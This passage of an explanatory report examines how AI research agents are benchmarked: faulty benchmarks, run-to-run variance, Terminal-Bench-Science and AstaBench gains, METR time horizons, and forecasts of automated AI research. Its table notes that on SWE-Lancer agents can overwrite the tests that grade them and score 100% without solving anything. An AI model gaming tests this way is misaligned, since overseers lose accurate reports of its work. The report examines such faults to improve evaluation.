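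Too little time, another common explanation for low scores, doesn't account for all of them. In *PAPERBENCHX*, every task allowed at least four hours, and GPT-5.6 Sol used an average of 3.3, so it evidently stopped early on many tasks. GPT-6 Astra used an average of six hours, and half of the tasks allowed seven or less, so a longer limit might have helped it more than Sol. Lee and colleagues set no time limit, and their agents still stopped before meeting all the requirements.

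### Scores that are too high or too low

Even with a good scaffold and enough time, an agent can get a wrong score because the benchmark is faulty. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, collected 17 widely used agent benchmarks, drew up a checklist and applied it to ten of them. They checked for task validity, which means that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability being tested, and outcome validity, which means that the grading passes an agent if and only if it has solved the task. Seven of the ten benchmarks had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in how they reported results.

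| Benchmark | Fault | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench (airline customer service) | An agent that does nothing passes the impossible requests | 38 points too high |
| SWE-Lancer (freelance programming) | Agents can overwrite the tests that grade them | An agent can score 100% without solving anything |
| KernelBench (code for graphics processors) | Tests vary the numbers in the data but not their arrangement | About 31 points too high |
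| OSWorld (use of a computer, web browser section) | Websites changed, which broke 13 of 46 tasks | 28 points too low |

The agent that did nothing on τ-bench outscored one based on GPT-4o. However, the figures for τ-bench and SWE-Lancer show what an agent could gain from the faults, not what leaderboard agents actually gained. An agent that makes an honest attempt at every task may benefit very little. The OSWorld figure, by contrast, comes from the scores of a real agent that lost credit on broken tasks.

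Only one of the ten benchmarks, MLE-bench, tests machine-learning research, so the audit is weak evidence about how often scientific benchmarks go wrong, though better evidence about how. Loose checks and leakage tend to make scores too high. In four MLE-bench competitions, for example, the files reveal the answers. Benchmarks that compare an agent's work with one published answer tend to give scores that are too low, as BixBench did before experts corrected its ambiguous questions.

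Small errors in a benchmark can change the rankings when agents have similar scores. Zhu and colleagues cite work on SWE-bench Verified that found that agents could pass 5.2% of tasks without a correct repair and that 24% of the top 50 places on the leaderboard were wrong.

Chance can change a ranking too. Bjarnason and colleagues ran the model Qwen3-32B ten times with identical settings, and its scores ranged from 21.4% to 26.4%. They calculate that testers typically need about nine runs of each agent to reliably detect a real improvement of two percentage points, but many published scores come from a single run.

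### Questions for readers

A reader of a demonstration can ask:

- How many problems did the system try, and how many attempts did it make at each? Nobody can work out a success rate without both numbers.
- Did the developers choose this problem before or after they saw progress on it?
- What did people supply before and during the run, and have they published their instructions?
- How did the developers check the result, and how often does that check accept wrong answers? A check that works well on easy problems may be almost useless on hard ones.
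- Who searched for earlier solutions, and where did they look?
- How much unsuccessful output did people have to read to find the success?

For a benchmark score, the useful questions are different:

- Does the score measure partial credit or full completion, and how many conditions must a complete success meet?
- How many tasks and how many runs is it based on?
- What would an agent that does nothing score, and what would qualified people score with the same time and tools?
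- Did the testers try more than one scaffold, and how many attempts ended because of a time limit, a refusal or a technical fault?
- Could the agent have found the answers in its files, on the internet or in its training data?
- Has anyone read a sample of the passes as well as the failures? Zhu and colleagues recommend looking for odd patterns. If agents keep failing easy tasks, the tasks may be impossible, and if they succeed only on the hard ones, they may have found a shortcut.

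## How fast scores rise and what this says about the pace of autonomy

Scores on research benchmarks can rise very fast. Terminal-Bench-Science consists of 70 tasks that scientists took from their own work. Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, solves 10.5% of them. The best model at the benchmark's release in August solved 30%, and GPT-6 Astra, released in September, solves 68.1%. But these tasks are of a particular kind, and other measures have risen much more slowly, so these gains don't show that agents could soon do all of research without people.

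### Terminal-Bench-Science

In Terminal-Bench-Science, an agent works at a command line and must produce something that code can test, such as an analysis, a simulation or a proof. In one task, it uses satellite images and a written protocol to classify 40 lakes on Greenland's ice by how they drained. In another, it proves an inequality in Lean. According to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench-Science* page, which includes the leaderboard, reviewers test every task with an agent that looks for shortcuts, and the grading code runs where the agent can't reach it.

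The rise was large in every field:

| Field | Tasks | Claude Opus 4.8 (May) | Claude Opus 5 (July) | GPT-6 Astra (September) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life sciences | 19 | 7.0% | 29.8% | 59.6% |
| Physical sciences | 17 | 21.6% | 27.5% | 58.8% |
| Earth sciences | 8 | 4.2% | 45.8% | 79.2% |
| Mathematical sciences | 17 | 7.8% | 25.5% | 80.4% |
| Engineering | 9 | 7.4% | 29.6% | 70.4% |
| All | 70 | 10.5% | 30.0% | 68.1% |

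Each agent attempts every task three times, for a total of 210 attempts. The leaderboard lists a margin of 3.2 points for GPT-6 Astra's score, which is the standard error if all 210 attempts are independent. But attempts at the same task tend to end the same way, so the standard error could be as large as 5.6 points when the score is used to estimate performance on similar tasks. Even then, the 95% range would be about 57% to 79%, far above the scores of earlier models. Claude Opus 5.5, released later in September, scored 63.3%, which is too close to GPT-6 Astra's score to tell which model is better.

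Each success also cost less. GPT-6 Astra's run cost $4,997, compared with $5,840 for Claude Opus 4.8, and had more successes, so each one cost about an eighth as much. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, another September model, did at least as well as Claude Opus 4.8 for $386.

### What else could explain the jump

Heavier use of the model is an unlikely explanation. GPT-6 Astra used about a quarter as many tokens as GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 22.4%.

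The setup matters more. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 40% on the public leaderboard but 52.6% in Anthropic's own test, according to the software company Vellum's blog. That gap is probably too large to be due to chance. Claude Opus 5, however, scored almost the same in both setups, 30.0% and 29.0%. A different setup can evidently change a score by ten points or more, but it seems unlikely to explain a rise from 30% to 68%.

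The choice of tasks probably exaggerated the jump. Only 70 of 920 proposals became tasks, and reviewers rejected those that leading systems already solved easily. Terminal-Bench reports that its difficulty was calibrated against Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which puts those two models at a disadvantage. Suppose two equally good models each solve half of 100 tasks, independently of each other. If a benchmark keeps only the 50 tasks that the first model fails, the first scores zero and the second scores about 50%. Real models fail many of the same tasks, so the effect is smaller, but a new model can still gain some points just by having different weaknesses.

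Contributors also developed the tasks in public, so some of them may have entered the training data of later models. Models from two companies made similar jumps in score within three weeks, which makes an accident in one company's data a less likely explanation. But both companies may have trained their models on similar work.

The best reason for caution is that GPT-6 Astra improved much less on other scientific tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of the model, compares it with the company's previous leading model, released two months earlier:

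| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 22.4% | 64.6% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (very hard mathematics) | 83.0% | 97.6% |
| GeneBench-Pro | 32.3% | 37.1% |
| LifeSciBench | 59.9% | 60.3% |

The share of replications fully completed in *PAPERBENCHX* rose by only about four points between the same two models. The jump on Terminal-Bench-Science therefore seems to reflect a real but fairly specific improvement in technical work that code can check. Judging by the two biology tests alone, little had changed.

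### AstaBench after eight months

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) published AstaBench in August 2025. It has more than 2,400 problems in four categories: scientific literature, coding, data analysis and research projects from start to finish. Ai2's *AstaBench update* (2026) reports results for six newer models in April 2026. The best overall score rose from about 53% to 58.0%, which Claude Opus 4.7 achieved.

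The modest gain of five points in eight months understates how much the models improved, because the earlier 53% came from Asta v0, a system that Ai2 had built for scientific work and that passed each problem to a specialized agent. The new models ran in a simple general scaffold. Ai2 found that they had made large gains in coding and whole projects over the first general-purpose models it tested, but only moderate gains in data analysis and literature.

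Agents have improved on whole projects, which they did very badly on at first. In the hardest set, the best agent of 2025 often completed 60% to 70% of the required steps but finished only 3% of the projects without a mistake. The update gives no new figure for full completion. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 10.2 points higher on whole projects than Claude Opus 4.6, but it took 54% more steps and cost 65% more.

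A Claude model also grades these projects, which may favor Anthropic's agents. Ai2 had to replace its previous grader, and the new one is stricter about invented results and placeholder code. Ai2 re-scored the earlier agents with the new grader, so the change shouldn't distort the comparison over time.

GPT-5.5 led the current general models in coding, data analysis and literature, but did worse than Claude Opus 4.7 on whole projects. Skill at the parts of research evidently doesn't guarantee skill at complete studies. All six models predate GPT-6 Astra, so AstaBench can't show whether the September jump extended to the skills that had improved least.

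### Tests chosen because models fail them

Readers expect a demonstration to be a selected success, but low scores at a benchmark's release are also partly a result of selection. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), a paper from METR, notes that benchmark authors often choose tasks that are hard for current models. It gives the example of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions whose authors filtered the candidates against the best models of the time.

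Such low scores often rise quickly. When Humanity's Last Exam came out in early 2025, the best model scored 13.4%, according to Understanding AI, and Gemini 3.1 later reached 44.7%. OpenAI's table lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 65.0%, though with tools.

When agents saturate a benchmark, researchers usually replace it with a harder one, which can hide progress. Terminal-Bench plans to do this within a single benchmark by retiring solved tasks and calibrating new ones against stronger models. Suppose an agent scores 68% on 70 tasks. If the developers replace 35 tasks that it solves 95% of the time with 35 that it solves 15% of the time, its score falls to 28%, although its ability has not changed. If they do this every few months, the best agent may always score about a third.

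The best score on BixBench similarly fell from 92% on its corrected questions to 48% on the much harder third version. MLE-bench kept the same 75 competitions, and its best score without a known leak rose from 16.9% to 61.3% in 18 months.

Faults in a benchmark can also make agents look less capable than they are. In May 2026, Terminal-Bench (2026) repaired 28 of the 89 tasks in an earlier set of software problems, and Claude Opus 4.6's score in one scaffold rose by 12.1%.

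A series of demonstrations can have the opposite effect and make progress look faster than it is. Suppose an agent solves 2% of the open problems it tries. If its developers try 100 problems this year, they can expect two successes. If lower prices let them try 1,000 next year, they can expect 20, and announcements will come ten times as often even though the agent is no more likely to solve any given problem. Cheaper attempts are still a real advance for anyone who wants more proofs.

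### METR's time horizon

METR tries to avoid the problem of changing tests by expressing ability in human working time. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a human expert takes on tasks that the model is predicted to complete half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this measures the difficulty of a task, not how long an agent can run. Agents usually finish much faster than people.

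METR pays skilled people to do many of the tasks, runs each agent on every task six times, and fits a curve to the successes and failures. The curve has this form:

*P*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Here *P* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and *b* determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is 40 hours and *b* is 1, an agent would succeed on 80% of ten-hour tasks and 20% of 160-hour tasks.

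Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, had a time horizon of about five hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which followed two and a half months later. The 95% range for the second figure was 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test set had too few long tasks that the model failed. METR labeled all estimates above 16 hours unreliable and built a larger test set with much longer tasks.

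Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published the results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra have a horizon of about a work week, and that the horizon has been doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows about tenfold in a year.

The doubling time is more reliable than the horizon itself. It depends somewhat on the tasks, and fell from 165 to 131 days when METR (2026) added new ones in January. But when ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, including the uncertainty in the human times, the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons would be too long or too short by a factor of 2.3 if the human times were systematically wrong by as much as two people typically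 differ. This matters for the November figures because most of the human times in the new task set are estimates.

A doubling also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks lasting from 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for models, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Recent doublings have been above that range, so this finding is no reason to discount them.

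A more important limitation for predicting research is that most of the tasks in METR's earlier set involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and all have clear instructions and a result that code can check. Agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole. The human times also come from people new to the project, who take longer than a scientist who has worked on it for years.

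METR therefore added some tasks that require judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas every model was clearly below it a year ago. There are too few tasks of this kind to calculate a reliable rate of improvement.

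### A work week or sixteen minutes

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares these horizons with records of real work inside AI companies. At 80% success, the horizon was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were roughly nine hours and six hours, or 33 and 41 times as long. Naam concludes that popular forecasts greatly overstate what agents can do.

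The figure for OpenAI is consistent with the company's published success rates for October, when agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks without help. A METR-style curve that fits both rates has an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes and a 50% horizon of about two hours. Even two hours is only a twentieth of a work week, so the gap is large at either level of reliability.

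Part of the gap comes from how each side counts. The OpenAI rates exclude successes in which a person stepped in. Some real tasks are also impossible to finish as written. If 15% of a company's tasks were impossible, an agent would need to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, and its 80% horizon could be very short even if it handled long tasks well. Critics have raised this possibility with Naam. The extrapolated figures are also uncertain, because Naam derived them from a general index of benchmark scores rather than from METR's direct measurements.

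These objections could shrink the gap considerably, but they probably wouldn't close it. Faisal reports that OpenAI acknowledges its models do worse on tasks from its own employees than on METR's original tasks. Hong found that no model met Epoch's standard for employees, even though the test included the two highest-ranked models on its benchmark index. An agent with a time horizon of a work week can often finish a well-specified week-long programming task, but a laboratory shouldn't expect it to complete a week of ordinary research.

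### How close autonomous research is

Forecasts can easily be too low. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would exceed 40. By March this prediction already looked too low, and by November the horizon was about 40 hours, though METR had changed its tasks in the meantime.

Newer models also make people faster at some research. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to speed up a model-training program. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5, which came out about four months later. The group with the newer model needed 4.4 hours to match what the other group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup. Random assignment makes this better evidence of causation than most company data. However, the pilot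 covers a single task with an easily measured result, the program's running time, and agents are strongest on tasks of this kind.

METR's assessment of Anthropic led several people to expect the automation of AI research sooner. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wrote on November 9 that a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems, less than a year away, though the estimates could be wrong or obstacles could appear. Three days later, Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, also moved strongly toward an earlier date for full automation, but was less sure that progress would then speed up without limit, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could hold it back.

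Mowshowitz and Naam both compare the present with *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of rapid automation. Mowshowitz considers reality several months ahead of the scenario, based on how fast models improve. Naam looks at how often agents finish real tasks alone and calculates that the scenario overstates real-world horizons more than a hundredfold. Both can be right if agents make people much faster but people still make the important decisions, as appears to be the case at OpenAI and Anthropic.

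Fuller autonomy depends on whether agents' judgment improves as quickly as their performance on checkable work has. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, has driven much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics. Newsroom America notes that this method is difficult to use when nobody can define success clearly or confirm it quickly, such as when a scientist picks a research direction. R&D World describes agents that ran for six days with budgets of $3,000. They reviewed literature, wrote code and ran experiments capably, but they kept pursuing weak hypotheses, and their papers earned reject scores. *Into the Unknown*, where no agent completed any of 15 follow-up studies, also suggests a problem with judgment. Neither result proves the problem will last, since Terminal-Bench-Science looked similarly difficult in August.

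Both November forecasts concern AI research, in which nearly every experiment runs on a computer. In other sciences, physical experiments limit the pace even if agents have perfect judgment. If a project spends 60% of its time waiting for physical experiments and agents do the other 40% ten times faster, the project speeds up only about 1.6-fold. GPT-5's six rounds of protein experiments, run mostly by robots, took six months. To go much faster, laboratories would need faster or parallel experiments, or agents that choose experiments well enough to need far fewer.
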